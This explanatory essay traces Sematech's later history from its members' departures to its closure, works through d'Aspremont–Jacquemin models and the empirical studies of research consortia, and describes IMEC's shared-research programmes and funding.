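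The timing also makes it unlikely that Sematech stopped the decline in chips. It had about 40 staff at the start of 1988 and did not turn to the suppliers until 1989. The suppliers' new machines were only beginning to reach chipmakers in 1992. AT&T warned that American firms usually gained share in recessions and lost it again when the market recovered.

Sematech has a better claim to have helped American equipment makers. Their share of the world market fell from 69 percent in 1983 to 45 percent in 1990, but by 1991 the decline had almost stopped. In 1989, members told Sematech that they expected to buy most of their advanced machines abroad. Three years later, Motorola was equipping a new factory with almost 80 percent American machines, although it had originally expected most to be foreign. Intel planned to buy $150 million more from American suppliers than it would have otherwise. Both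 companies wanted the subsidy to continue, but they were choosing machines for their own factories, where a bad choice would have cost them far more than their dues.

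## Sematech's departures, independence and closure

While Motorola and Intel were placing larger orders with American toolmakers, other founding members were leaving Sematech. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992. Flamm and Wang count three departures that year, "for a variety of reasons". The third was almost certainly Harris, which GAO still listed as a member in September.

### The first firms to leave

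After Sematech shifted its focus to suppliers, LSI Logic and Harris got little of what they had joined for. Even Sematech's own factory was in doubt. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Bill George, a Motorola executive who became Sematech's chief operating officer that year, carried a notebook with a page headed "Reasons we should have a fab" (a factory).

Sematech's members had never agreed on what they were paying for. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said some companies had expected Sematech to give them the next generation of technology, while others had expected joint research on manufacturing.

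Micron's reasons for leaving are less clear. It was the only member that did not respond to GAO's 1992 survey. As one of the last American DRAM makers, it probably had more to teach the other members about cheap production than to learn from them.

Micron rejoined Sematech in 2007, but only for its manufacturing programme, whose goals a Micron spokesperson called "better aligned for our business needs" (Semiconductor Digest, 2007). That programme included benchmarking. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how this worked in Sematech's earlier years. Members submitted about 50 measurements of their factories' performance, and each could recognize only its own figures. One company found that it paid more for electricity than any other member, and used the figures to negotiate a lower rate. A firm with a strong process could learn from such comparisons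 without revealing the process. Even so, Micron left again, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal.

Smaller members had more trouble using the results. A company needed engineers in Austin to follow the research and others at home with time to apply it. CSIS notes that smaller firms found it especially hard to spare their best people. Sematech also delivered much of its research as better machines, so a company gained little until it next equipped a factory, which small chipmakers seldom did.

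Flamm and Wang describe Horrigan's study of how members' share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. Shares in members that made chips and used them in their own equipment, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose strongly. Shares in Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices rose little. Investors may have expected companies that sold chips to pass their savings on to customers through lower prices, and IBM, as its own customer, to keep them.

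Members also lost less by leaving once Sematech gave up their year of exclusive access to new machines. A former member could stop paying dues and still get the same machine within months.

### Giving up federal money

In 1992 DARPA wanted to replace Sematech's annual grant with payments for individual projects, some of them at universities and other companies. Sematech's officials objected that this would favour research that took ten years to reach a factory over work that members could use in two or three. They suggested that the government keep paying until one of the largest members left because it was no longer getting enough in return. Under that arrangement, the subsidy could have lasted indefinitely if the largest members stayed satisfied.

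In July 1994 Sematech's members proposed, through a board vote, to phase out its federal grant, by then $90 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sematech May Begin Phasing Out $90 Million in Federal Funding*. The board also planned to scale back the consortium, which had about 800 staff.

The consortium's final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997), linked the decision to the industry's recovery. American chipmakers had overtaken their Japanese rivals in world market share in 1992. The last federal grant, $50 million in fiscal year 1996, brought the government's total to $848 million, compared with $863 million from the members. Moore said that the decision surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own".

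DARPA already wanted to end the grant and the members were planning a smaller organisation, so they gave up less than it might seem. They also gained more freedom to choose their partners. In 1995 Sematech decided to work with foreign chipmakers, which would have been hard to defend for long if American taxpayers had still been paying half its costs.

Independence freed Sematech from federal audits and from the spending rules that came with the grant. The consortium kept the equipment it had bought with public and private money, and invited DARPA to continue sending a non-voting representative to its board.

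More importantly, Sematech changed whom it was supposed to help. In 1993 the board had defined its mission as keeping the United States "number one in the global semiconductor industry". Its new mission statement, in February 1996, promised members "shared competitive advantage" and did not mention the United States. Sematech acknowledged that its work on equipment had considerably benefited companies outside the consortium. Those benefits had helped justify a public subsidy, but members paying the whole cost wanted something that outsiders did not get.

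Flamm and Wang report that members paid more after the subsidy ended than they had while it lasted. Some of this money came from new foreign members, but the increase is still good evidence that companies found Sematech useful. It does not show that the subsidy had been unnecessary. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the session where Moore spoke, doubted that Sematech would have formed without the government. He said the government's participation had made most of the companies feel that they could not risk being left out. David Mowery, an economist, agreed that the money had helped to bring firms together, but asked whether a shorter grant or a loan would have worked as well.

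Sematech's own estimate of what taxpayers received is not credible. It counted $34.7 billion in taxes from its member companies as the government's return on investment, but IBM, Intel and the other members would have paid most of those taxes even if Sematech had never existed.

### Taking in foreign rivals

Sematech first opened its research to foreign firms because chipmakers were preparing to move from wafers 200 mm across to wafers 300 mm across, which have 2.25 times the area and hold more than twice as many chips. A factory needs new machines for almost every step to use the larger wafers. Moore said the industry had to move in "lock step", because toolmakers could not afford to develop separate generations of equipment for both sizes.

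Some suppliers complained that Sematech had pushed for the move to 300 mm wafers too early, and that they had invested in the new machines before chipmakers were willing to buy them. American chipmakers could not solve this problem alone, because the suppliers also sold to Europe and Asia and needed to know when customers there would be ready.

The consortium admitted foreign companies in three steps, starting in 1996 with a separate programme, the International 300 mm Initiative. Its members included Philips, Siemens and SGS-Thomson from Europe; Samsung, Hyundai and LG from South Korea; and TSMC from Taiwan.

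In April 1998 Sematech set up a subsidiary, International Sematech, to include foreign firms in more of its research. Semiconductor Digest reported that five foreign companies joined, while Samsung and LG declined and gave up their places in the 300 mm programme. Sematech did not invite any Japanese companies. In January 2000 Sematech and the subsidiary merged under the name International Sematech, according to *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*. The combined organisation's 13 corporate members, five of them foreign, accounted for a much larger share of world chip sales than the founders had in 1987.

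Japanese firms had formed their own consortium, Selete, in 1996, partly because many of them could not afford to develop 300 mm equipment alone. According to the National Academies' *Current Japanese Partnerships*, Selete had 11 Japanese shareholders, a budget of about $100 million and no government money. Samsung became one of its customers. Before Sematech admitted Japanese members, Selete and International Sematech agreed on common ways to measure the performance of 300 mm machines and exchanged test data.

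Rising costs were one reason to bring in more companies. Sematech reported that the price of a new chip factory had been doubling every 29 months in the 1980s. In the 1990s the price rose by about 15 percent a year, which still doubled it every five years. Each additional member reduced what the others paid for common research.

Many of Sematech's members were already working with foreign companies. By 1992 IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba and Siemens, as was Texas Instruments with Hitachi, and Advanced Micro Devices had a joint project with Fujitsu. A ban on foreign firms would have kept out the members' own partners. When someone at the symposium asked whether foreign companies would use international consortia to draw on American expertise, Moore replied that the industry had "general problems that we all have to solve".

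Sematech's research had always been hard to keep inside the United States, because its suppliers needed to sell their machines abroad. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan argues that Sematech helped make manufacturing equipment a common platform, leaving chipmakers to compete on their products. It links this to the industry's split between companies that only design chips and those, such as TSMC, that manufacture them for others. If the museum is right, the effort to save American toolmakers also helped firms in Taiwan and South Korea catch up, since they could buy the same machines.

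Some founding members disliked the new arrangement. Motorola decided to leave in the late 1990s and said Sematech's priorities had changed with the new members, according to Tech Monitor. National Semiconductor had already left, and Sematech had to persuade Lucent and Conexant to stay. Tech Monitor also reported that Sematech struggled to find precompetitive work because members spent far more on their own research and did not want to share details of their processes.

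Moore was most disappointed that almost no new American companies had joined Sematech, although many had entered the industry since 1987. One likely reason is that many of the newcomers had no factories.

### The roadmap and the shorter interval between nodes

The US chipmakers' trade association formed a committee in 1992 to write the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, and Sematech played a central part. The roadmap gave dates for future process nodes and described the machines, materials and research each would need. In 1998 Sematech and the association asked chipmakers abroad to help write it, and the 1999 edition became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

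During the same decade, new nodes began to arrive faster. Michael Polcari of IBM told the symposium that the interval between nodes had fallen from about three years to two over the previous few years.

Each node shrank the smallest features on a chip to about 70 percent of their previous size, which roughly halved the area of a transistor and doubled the number that could fit in the same space. Over 12 years, introducing a node every three years doubles chip density four times, for a 16-fold increase, while introducing one every two years doubles it six times, for a 64-fold increase.

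A shared timetable can shorten the interval because a node depends on many suppliers. A lithography system's light source, lenses, masks and light-sensitive coating must all suit the same wavelength of light. If the lens and mask makers could be ready in two years but the coating maker plans to take three, the node will take three years, and the new lenses and masks will go unused for a year. If all three companies know early that chipmakers want the node in two years, the coating maker can start sooner or hire more people. A consortium can also find out which part is likely to be late and pay for extra work on it.

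Agreeing on a timetable may also make chipmakers compete harder. Each company can see when its rivals expect to reach the next node. If it gets there a few months earlier, it can sell better or cheaper chips before they do. If several companies try this, they will want their suppliers to deliver sooner, and the next edition of the roadmap will need earlier dates.

A timetable could instead slow companies down if they treated its dates as a limit. A chipmaker has less reason to hurry when it knows nobody can buy the necessary machines for another two years. The shorter interval suggests this was not the main effect in the 1990s.

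According to Flamm and Wang, Sematech adopted a long-range plan in 1992 that called for significantly less time between new technologies. The plan came before the change that Polcari described, so the members did not invent the goal afterwards to take credit for it.

It is much harder to show that the roadmap caused the change. Chip companies helped write it, so some of its dates probably recorded what they were going to do anyway. They also had other reasons to move faster, including competition in microprocessors and the arrival of strong manufacturers in South Korea and Taiwan. By 2000, companies in the United States, Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan were all preparing factories for 300 mm wafers at about the same rate. A shared roadmap could explain this, but so could competition among companies that bought the same machines.

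There was also no second chip industry, one without a roadmap, to use as a comparison. Competition probably gave companies the reason to speed up, while the roadmap helped their suppliers keep pace.

The faster pace was expensive. Polcari said engineers could once use the same wavelength of light for several generations of chips, but now had to replace the whole lithography system more often. He called the time and resources this took a "huge tax" on the industry. Higher costs gave companies more reason to share research, but they also forced some to give up on the newest nodes, which left fewer members to share the research.

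### Albany and the end

Sematech gave up federal money in 1996 but later accepted a subsidy from the state of New York. In 2003 it formed a partnership with the state university at Albany, which was building a large centre for chip research. It moved its headquarters there from Austin in 2007, and its manufacturing programme followed in 2011.

By then only a few companies were still developing the newest nodes. *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?*, a post on the industry blog SemiWiki, asked whether consolidation had removed the need for the consortium. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had become large enough to deal with toolmakers directly, and IMEC in Belgium offered another place for the research they still wanted to share.

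Intel and Samsung both withdrew around the middle of the 2010s. A notice in the Federal Register (2015), which Sematech had to file to keep its protection from treble damages, listed ten departures, including Qualcomm, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and Renesas of Japan. Renesas had inherited chip businesses from three of Sematech's original rivals, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, which were among the five firms in the VLSI project that had helped inspire Sematech. LSI Corporation, the renamed LSI Logic, was also on the list, so it had evidently rejoined after quitting in 1992.

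SemiWiki gave Sematech a failing grade for protecting the American chip industry, because most of the industry had moved overseas. But the members had dropped that goal from their mission statement almost two decades earlier. They left when the research no longer seemed worth the dues.

In 2015 the State University of New York Polytechnic Institute absorbed what remained of Sematech. One group, in which purchasing and quality managers from chip factories deal with problems in the supply of materials, moved to a consulting firm and continued to meet.

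## What economists found about pooled research

Sematech's members could judge whether it was worth their dues, but their satisfaction is weak evidence of its effect on everyone else, because rival firms can profit from pooling research whether they then do more of it or less. In the 1980s economists began to work out which to expect, and they later checked their predictions against data on Sematech and on Japan's consortia.

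### A model of two rivals

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, who cite Japan's VLSI project and MCC as examples of the cooperation they had in mind. Two identical firms make the same product. They decide how much research to do, and then how much to sell. The more they sell, the lower the price:

> price = a − bQ

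Here Q is the two firms' total output, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b sets how fast the price falls. Research makes the product cheaper to produce. If the firms do amounts x₁ and x₂ of research, firm 1's cost per unit is:

> A − x₁ − βx₂

A is a firm's unit cost without any research. The spillover, β, is the share of one firm's cost reduction that the other also gets, from 0 to 1. If β is 0.8, research that cuts firm 2's unit cost by $10 also cuts firm 1's by $8, for free. Research gets harder as a firm does more of it. An amount x costs γx²/2, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.

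After the research, each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other sells. Solving for both firms at once gives firm 1's output:

> q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The last term, (2β − 1)x₂, explains most of the model's results. Firm 2's research lowers firm 1's costs through the spillover, but it also makes firm 2 a tougher competitor. Firm 2's research raises firm 1's sales if β is above one half, which makes the term positive, and reduces them if β is below one half.

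Firm 1's profit on its sales, before it pays for research, comes to bq₁². When the firms plan separately, each adds research until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. Both firms end up with the same amount, x, where:

> 2(2 − β)[(a − A) + (1 + β)x] / 9b = γx

In the model's version of a research consortium, the firms plan research together to maximize their joint profit but still compete for customers. They now also count the effect of each unit of research on their partner, which adds 2β − 1 to the 2 − β at the front of the equation and makes it 1 + β. The rest of the equation stays the same, so joint planning increases research only when 1 + β is larger than 2 − β, which means the spillover β must exceed one half.

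A merged firm controls output as well as research. At the same unit cost, it sells a quarter less than two competing firms would together, which keeps the price higher. It therefore keeps more of the gain from each cost reduction and does more research than the consortium.

| Arrangement | Research per firm |
|---|---|
| Separate rivals | (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)] |
| Joint research, separate sales | (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²] |
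| Merger | (a − A)(1 + β) / [4bγ − (1 + β)²] |

### The consortium and the merger in numbers

Let a = 170, A = 70, b = 1 and γ = 2, so the product costs 70 per unit to make before any research.

| Spillover | Arrangement | Research per firm | Unit cost | Total output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8 | Separate rivals | 17.5 | 38.4 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| β = 0.8 | Joint research | 31.3 | 13.8 | 104.2 | 65.8 |
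| β = 0.8 | Merger | 37.8 | 1.9 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| β = 0.2 | Separate rivals | 26.3 | 38.4 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| β = 0.2 | Joint research | 15.9 | 51.0 | 79.4 | 90.6 |
| β = 0.2 | Merger | 18.3 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 109.0 |

When spillovers are high, the merged firm does the most research and cuts its unit cost to almost nothing, yet its customers pay more than they would if the firms had stayed separate. The consortium does somewhat less research but passes much more of the benefit on to customers, because its members still have to undercut each other. A government that cared about buyers as well as technology would choose the consortium, though one that wanted only better technology might choose the merger.

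When spillovers are low, the firms should stay separate. Each does research mainly to take sales from the other, and firms that plan together lose that motive. In a correction published under the same title as their original article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) found that a merged firm does more research than separate rivals when the spillover rate, β, exceeds 0.41. The original article had reversed an inequality, which made merging look better for research at low spillovers than it was.

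In this example, joint research raises the firms' combined profit by about 7 percent in both cases, but the price falls by a fifth in one and rises by a tenth in the other. So the willingness of Sematech's members to keep paying after the subsidy ended doesn't show that the public gained.

All three arrangements produce less research than would be best for firms and customers together. At β = 0.2, the best amount is 46.9 per firm, but even separate rivals do only 26.3. In the model, this shortfall could justify a subsidy, although firms would form the consortium without one.

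### What the model leaves out

The consortium in the model does less than a real one because its members agree on budgets but learn no more from each other than before, so β stays the same. Flamm and Wang distinguish this coordination from information sharing, in which firms pass on results that each would otherwise have had to produce. A joint laboratory is supposed to do both. If pooling raised β from 0.2 to 0.8, research would increase from 26.3 to 31.3 per firm, and output from 87.7 to 104.2. Firms that learn little from each other beforehand can therefore still form a useful consortium if they share their results.

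D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model assumes that knowledge leaks at a fixed rate, β, and that neither firm can hold anything back, though real firms may. In their correction, they accept that β depends on the kind of research, the product and the contract between the firms. They expect more spillover from general, precompetitive research than from applied development, and put β at 1 only where communication is perfect, for example in integrated laboratories. β was much lower for the Sematech engineer whose employer told her to lock her file cabinet.

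The two firms in the model are also identical, so neither has more to teach than to learn. The model therefore can't explain the problem Micron probably had at Sematech or Mitsubishi's eagerness to join the VLSI project. Lukatch and Plasmans (2000), in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers*, extend the model to firms of different sizes.

In the model, research always succeeds, and an amount x of research reduces the unit cost by exactly x. There is never a reason to try two approaches in case one fails, so the model undervalues separate laboratories. Unlike models of AI races, it also leaves out time, so it cannot show whether pooling makes an advance arrive sooner.

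In practice, consortium members also do their own research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do both joint and independent research, and finds that each kind makes the other more productive. In the model, joint work makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the firms' research, and the share is larger when spillovers are high. The share was much smaller at Sematech, where six members spent about $2.2 billion on research in 1991 and paid at most $90 million in dues, or about 4 percent.

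### Did Sematech's members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow looked for Sematech's effect in company accounts. Members' total research spending should have risen if Sematech committed them to high-spillover research, and fallen if it mainly kept them from duplicating each other's work.

The possible increase was small, since members paid only about $100 million a year in total. The possible saving was much larger. There were 14 equal members and the government matched their dues, so each member got access to $28 of research for every dollar it paid.

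The data covered 71 American companies listed as semiconductor firms between 1970 and 1993, including six of Sematech's founders: Intel, Texas Instruments, Advanced Micro Devices, National Semiconductor, Micron and LSI Logic. Members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, while other firms' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Some of that larger rise may have come from new companies that did a lot of research but had few sales yet. Irwin and Klenow therefore allowed for each firm's age, its usual level of research, its research spending the year before and conditions across the industry in each year.

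After these adjustments, Sematech membership reduced research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales. At 1.4 percent, the six members, which spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, would have spent $2.5 billion without Sematech. The often-quoted saving of $300 million a year comes from this calculation and equals about 9 percent of all research spending in the sample.

The saving is less surprising given that each dollar of Sematech research had to replace only about nine cents of a member's own research spending. A member that paid 1 percent of its sales in dues and still saved 1.4 percent of sales overall must have cut its own research by 2.4 percent of sales, and each dollar of dues gave it access to $28 of Sematech research.

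Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 Sematech members how the consortium had affected their research spending. Only five replied. Three said it had not changed their total spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

The estimates for other outcomes were weaker. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to other firms, several times more than they could have saved on research, so something else was probably helping them too. Sematech had no clear effect on investment, and labour productivity varied too much from year to year for the data to show whether Sematech affected it. The main result also depends on comparing members with outsiders, so if Sematech led outsiders to do more research, for instance, members would appear to have cut back even if they hadn't.

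### Why a smaller budget is ambiguous

Irwin and Klenow interpret the lower spending as efficiency, since firms that share results can learn as much for less money. But firms also spend less when they agree to compete less, and the worked example allows for both explanations.

When rival firms work separately with a spillover of 0.2, each spends 693 on research, and the unit cost falls to 38.4. If they share results but still set their own budgets, the spillover rises to 0.8 and spending drops to 308 per firm. The unit cost is still 38.4, although it matches exactly only because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from one half. Customers lose nothing, and the firms save more than half their research budgets.

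Suppose instead that the firms share nothing new and only plan their budgets together. Spending drops to 252, but the unit cost rises to 51.0 and customers pay more. This cut looks much like the efficient one in the accounts, and profits rise in both cases. Telling the two cuts apart would require evidence on costs or productivity, where Irwin and Klenow's data were least informative.

Sematech's rules make the harmful explanation less likely. A company that agreed to a modest joint programme in Austin could still spend as much as it liked on its own research to compete with the other members. Members also no longer needed to duplicate some work, such as testing the same machines. Efficiency is the more likely explanation, but the spending figures alone don't show it.

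### The reassessment

Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the original data and could not reproduce many of Irwin and Klenow's published results. Irwin and Klenow had switched two sets of figures, one measuring research against sales and the other against assets. They had also reported a cut of 1.04 percentage points that should have been 0.01, or practically nothing. That estimate gave every company equal weight. When larger companies counted for more, the cut was still about 1.5 points, so the finding depended heavily on the biggest firms.

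The comparison group was another weakness. Twelve of the 71 companies had no direct part in making or designing chips, and eleven made only simple components such as single transistors. All six Sematech members were large chipmakers with a broad range of products, and the sample included only a handful of similar companies outside the consortium. When Flamm and Wang limited the comparison group to those companies, the estimated cut ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, and none of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

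Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, which made the results less precise. Among the broad chipmakers, Sematech membership appeared to raise research spending by 1.2 percent of sales when all companies were weighted equally, but to lower it by 2.3 percent when larger companies were given more weight. Sematech had changed considerably over the decade, so a single average effect may not have meant much. They concluded, with stated reservations, that Sematech seemed to have reduced its members' research spending "somewhat".

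They also studied companies that supplied Sematech's members with machines and materials. Suppliers that worked with the consortium generally appeared to do more research, as one would hope after Sematech turned its attention to them, but the estimates were again too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Their objections to the reasoning matter more than the reporting errors. Irwin and Klenow assumed that Sematech's research replaced work that members would have done themselves, but it could instead have made further work worthwhile. Suppose two chipmakers each need $30 million of preliminary research before they can start a $20 million project of their own, and each project would earn $40 million. Alone, neither goes ahead, because it would spend $50 million to earn $40 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes a profit, and their combined research rises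 from nothing to $70 million.

When sharing research saves money, it makes the industry more profitable, which can attract new companies that do their own research. Total research spending therefore may not fall, even if the existing firms spend less.

Flamm and Wang also dispute the claim that there is no case for subsidizing a consortium formed only to share results. A firm usually can't charge each customer the full value they get from its invention, so society can gain more from research than the firm earns, even if no rival learns from it. That makes a subsidy defensible in some cases, though the argument applies equally to research by a single firm.

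### What worked in Japan

Sematech is a single consortium, and nobody can say what its members would have done without it. Japan's government sponsored so many consortia that Branstetter and Sakakibara could compare them with one another. Of those formed between 1980 and 1992, about 145 had enough data to use. They counted members' patents before, during and after each project in the technologies it covered, rather than measuring members' spending.

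Patenting rose after a consortium began, both at member companies and at similar companies that had not joined, presumably because the government chose promising fields. In the simplest comparison, patenting rose much more at members than at the others. In the strictest one, which allowed for lasting differences between firms and between projects, membership increased patenting by only about 5 percent.

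The timing also supports the suspicion that firms saved their best ideas for themselves. Members' lead over other companies shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most projects were ending, then grew sharply once the firms, rather than the consortium, could own the patents.

The clearest finding is that companies gained more patents from a consortium when its members patented in similar fields. Branstetter and Sakakibara assumed that such companies could learn more from each other, and scored each consortium from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical patent portfolios. The average was 0.47. By one of their estimates, a consortium scoring 0.21 higher, a typical difference, gained about 14 percent more patents per member. The effect held when they followed the same company through different consortia, so it wasn't just that better companies had joined better projects.

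Product-market rivalry between consortium members seemed to reduce patenting, as the theory predicts. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured rivalry by how often members competed across 591 product markets, and found that a typical increase went with about 8 percent fewer patents. But the effect became statistically insignificant in their strictest test, and in a smaller set of consortia more rivalry went with more patents.

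On average, a consortium member competed with another member in only about 17 percent of its markets, partly because the government often chose firms that did not compete directly. The five chipmakers in the VLSI project and the memory-chip companies in Sematech competed much more closely, so the Japanese results may understate how hard it is to get such firms to cooperate.

Consortia that did more basic research gained more patents. Research managers rated how basic or applied the work was at 53 consortia, and a consortium rated half a point more basic on a five-point scale gained roughly 30 percent more patents per member. The ratings are subjective, and patent counts include inventions that nobody uses. The Fifth Generation project could have done well by this measure even though its members sold almost nothing that came out of it. Sematech's improvements in testing machines might have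 earned few patents while saving its members a great deal of money.

*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), an earlier study by the same economists, found that companies that joined consortia frequently spent more on research, the opposite of the Sematech result, and also got more out of it. Interviews for their later study suggested one explanation. When a consortium's technology looked likely to sell, members often ran a parallel programme in their own laboratories to bring it to market quickly. Joint research then encouraged private research instead of replacing it, much as in Flamm and Wang's example. Consortia therefore did not eliminate duplication, and members duplicated most where they expected to make money.

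The size of a consortium's budget had little measurable effect on its results. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this as a sign that the choice of members and subject matters more than the money, though they acknowledge having to estimate how each budget was divided, which could hide a real effect. Centralization did not seem to matter either, since consortia with a common laboratory and tight management did no better by this measure than those whose members mostly worked at their own sites.

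## IMEC and other research institutes shared by competing firms

The VLSI laboratory closed on schedule after four years, and Sematech ended after its largest members lost interest. IMEC, the chip research institute in Leuven, Belgium, has run since 1984, and the companies that use it do not control it. The government of Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, founded IMEC with about $72 million, according to *Imec* (Shivakumar 2024), a study for the think tank CSIS. The institute began with about 70 employees.

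Flanders wanted IMEC to work with local companies and universities, but the region had too little chip industry to keep it busy, so its managers looked for partners abroad. IMEC now has more than 6,500 staff, according to its *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026). Its partners include TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which compete to make the most advanced chips.

### How an affiliation programme works

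IMEC earns most of its income from joint research, much of it in Industrial Affiliation Programmes, where several companies share the cost of precompetitive research on one subject. Companies choose which programmes to join and pay a fee to do so. Shivakumar contrasts this with Sematech, which required members to commit to all of its programmes. Sematech had relaxed that rule by 2007, when it let Micron rejoin for one programme.

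The fee gives a company access to IMEC's earlier results on the subject, including patents, so a newcomer does not have to repeat old work. The company can also send researchers to Leuven to work alongside IMEC's staff and researchers from rival firms. These visiting researchers bring factory experience that IMEC would otherwise lack, since it doesn't mass-produce chips. IMEC's staff continue the work after the visitors leave, so IMEC depends less on borrowed researchers than ICOT did.

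IMEC owns the results of the shared research, licenses them to every company that took part, and uses them in later programmes. A company that wants more than an ordinary licence has to negotiate. It might ask for joint ownership of an invention that its own researcher helped to make, or it can pay for an exclusive licence. IMEC may ask for a royalty on the company's sales in return.

If a company doesn't want its rivals to see the work at all, it can hire IMEC under a private contract. IMEC has helped ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, produce sensor chips for its equipment.

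Like members of Japan's consortia, IMEC's partners may keep their best ideas for their own laboratories. This probably does less harm at IMEC, because its staff have ideas of their own and a company can use the laboratory under a private contract without giving its idea away.

### Three rivals in one programme

Suppose three chipmakers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, join an IMEC lithography programme on light-sensitive coatings. Each company pays €10 million of the €40 million cost, and IMEC covers the rest with public money. IMEC gives all three its earlier data on coatings. Its staff and the companies' researchers then find a way of baking the coating that produces smoother lines.

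A Birch researcher and an IMEC engineer also invent a way to find flaws in the coating, and Birch's contract makes it a co-owner of the invention. Cedar pays IMEC separately to adapt the baking method to its next memory chip. Alder works out the best temperatures and timings for its own factory and keeps them secret.

| Result | Owner | Can Alder use it? | Can Birch use it? | Can Cedar use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
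| Earlier data on coatings | IMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baking method | IMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Way to find flaws | IMEC and Birch | Yes, under licence | Yes, as co-owner | Yes, under licence |
| Baking method for Cedar's memory chip | Cedar | No | No | Yes |
| Settings for Alder's factory | Alder | Yes | No | No |

Co-ownership doesn't let Birch stop its two rivals from using the invention, but it may let Birch license the invention to its suppliers, depending on the contract.

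Each company gets €40 million of research for €10 million, and can still use its private research to make a better chip than the others. If a fourth chipmaker joins the next coatings programme, IMEC can license the baking method to it too, so the first three have paid for a head start that may last only a few years.

### Why direct competitors accept it

IMEC makes prototypes and small batches of chips for customers, but it does not compete with them in the mass market. Most large chip research centres are in places with big chip companies and tend to favour them, but Belgium has no big chip company. In 2008 IMEC refused to join projects under Eureka, a European research scheme, because it thought they often supported "national champions". It later took part in a few.

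IMEC also has equipment that few companies would want to buy. Luc Van den hove, then its chief executive, said in 2024 that IMEC had invested more than $5 billion in its research line. In 2016 IMEC added a cleanroom (a nearly dust-free hall for making chips) that cost more than €1 billion, including its equipment. The Flemish government paid a tenth, and more than €900 million came from joint research with over 90 companies, an average of about €10 million each.

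Equipment makers often provide machines for free. In return, chipmakers who might buy the machines try them out in Leuven, as Sematech's members once tested GCA's steppers in their factories.

IMEC set out to work three to ten years ahead of the industry's needs. Chipmakers have fewer finished process recipes to protect at that stage, so IMEC can do process research that Sematech's members were reluctant to pool.

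Companies can also leave one programme and stay in others, a choice that LSI Logic and Harris did not have at Sematech. But IMEC doesn't treat all its customers alike. In 2003 it recruited Samsung, Intel and other large chipmakers as "core partners", which got advantages over other companies and could take part in all seven of its programmes for the 45 nm node. Core partners' researchers also help review every project twice a year, so the biggest customers probably have the most influence.

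### Who pays for IMEC

IMEC's revenue in 2023 was €941 million. Companies paid 75 percent of it, Flanders 16 percent, the European Union 6 percent and other government programmes 3 percent. From the start, Flanders wanted half the money to come from outside government, and IMEC reached that target in the mid-1990s. In 2024 IMEC counted more than 600 partner companies.

The remaining subsidy, about €235 million in 2023, pays for work that companies won't yet fund. Van den hove said IMEC had to plan 10 to 20 years ahead and "pre-invest" in technologies too early for industry. Economists would expect firms to neglect such research, so this is a better use of public money than cutting the price of programmes companies would pay for anyway.

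Governments are paying a larger share of IMEC's newest project, NanoIC, a pilot line (a small factory for testing new processes) for chips beyond the 2 nm node. The EU and Flanders are providing €1.4 billion, or 56 percent, and companies €1.1 billion. IMEC opened a 2,000-square-metre cleanroom for it in early 2026 and plans to build another twice as large, according to *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC*.

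Critics ask why a region should subsidize research for multinational companies that have no factories there. An independent analysis in 2020 found that each euro from Flanders added €7 to the Belgian economy and returned €3.70 in taxes. Those ratios are high partly because companies pay IMEC almost five euros for every euro from Flanders. If companies would have paid some of that money without the subsidy, the ratios overstate its effect.

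### Limits of the model

IMEC's lithography research depends on ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print very fine lines using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. If ASML delivers a machine late, IMEC cannot buy one elsewhere. The two have worked together for three decades, and in March 2025 IMEC signed an agreement to install ASML's equipment in the NanoIC line.

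IMEC also needs the industry to agree on which technology to adopt next. In 2012 Flanders offered to help pay for cleanrooms for wafers 450 mm across, but chipmakers never settled on that size, and IMEC expanded its 300 mm laboratory instead.

IMEC is neutral between companies from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but less so between those countries and China. Export controls restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and the major Chinese companies do not take part in IMEC's programmes. *Belgium Is Not Just Chocolate and Beer*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that IMEC has been winding down its ties with China and strengthening those with the other four countries. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus became a core partner in 2023.

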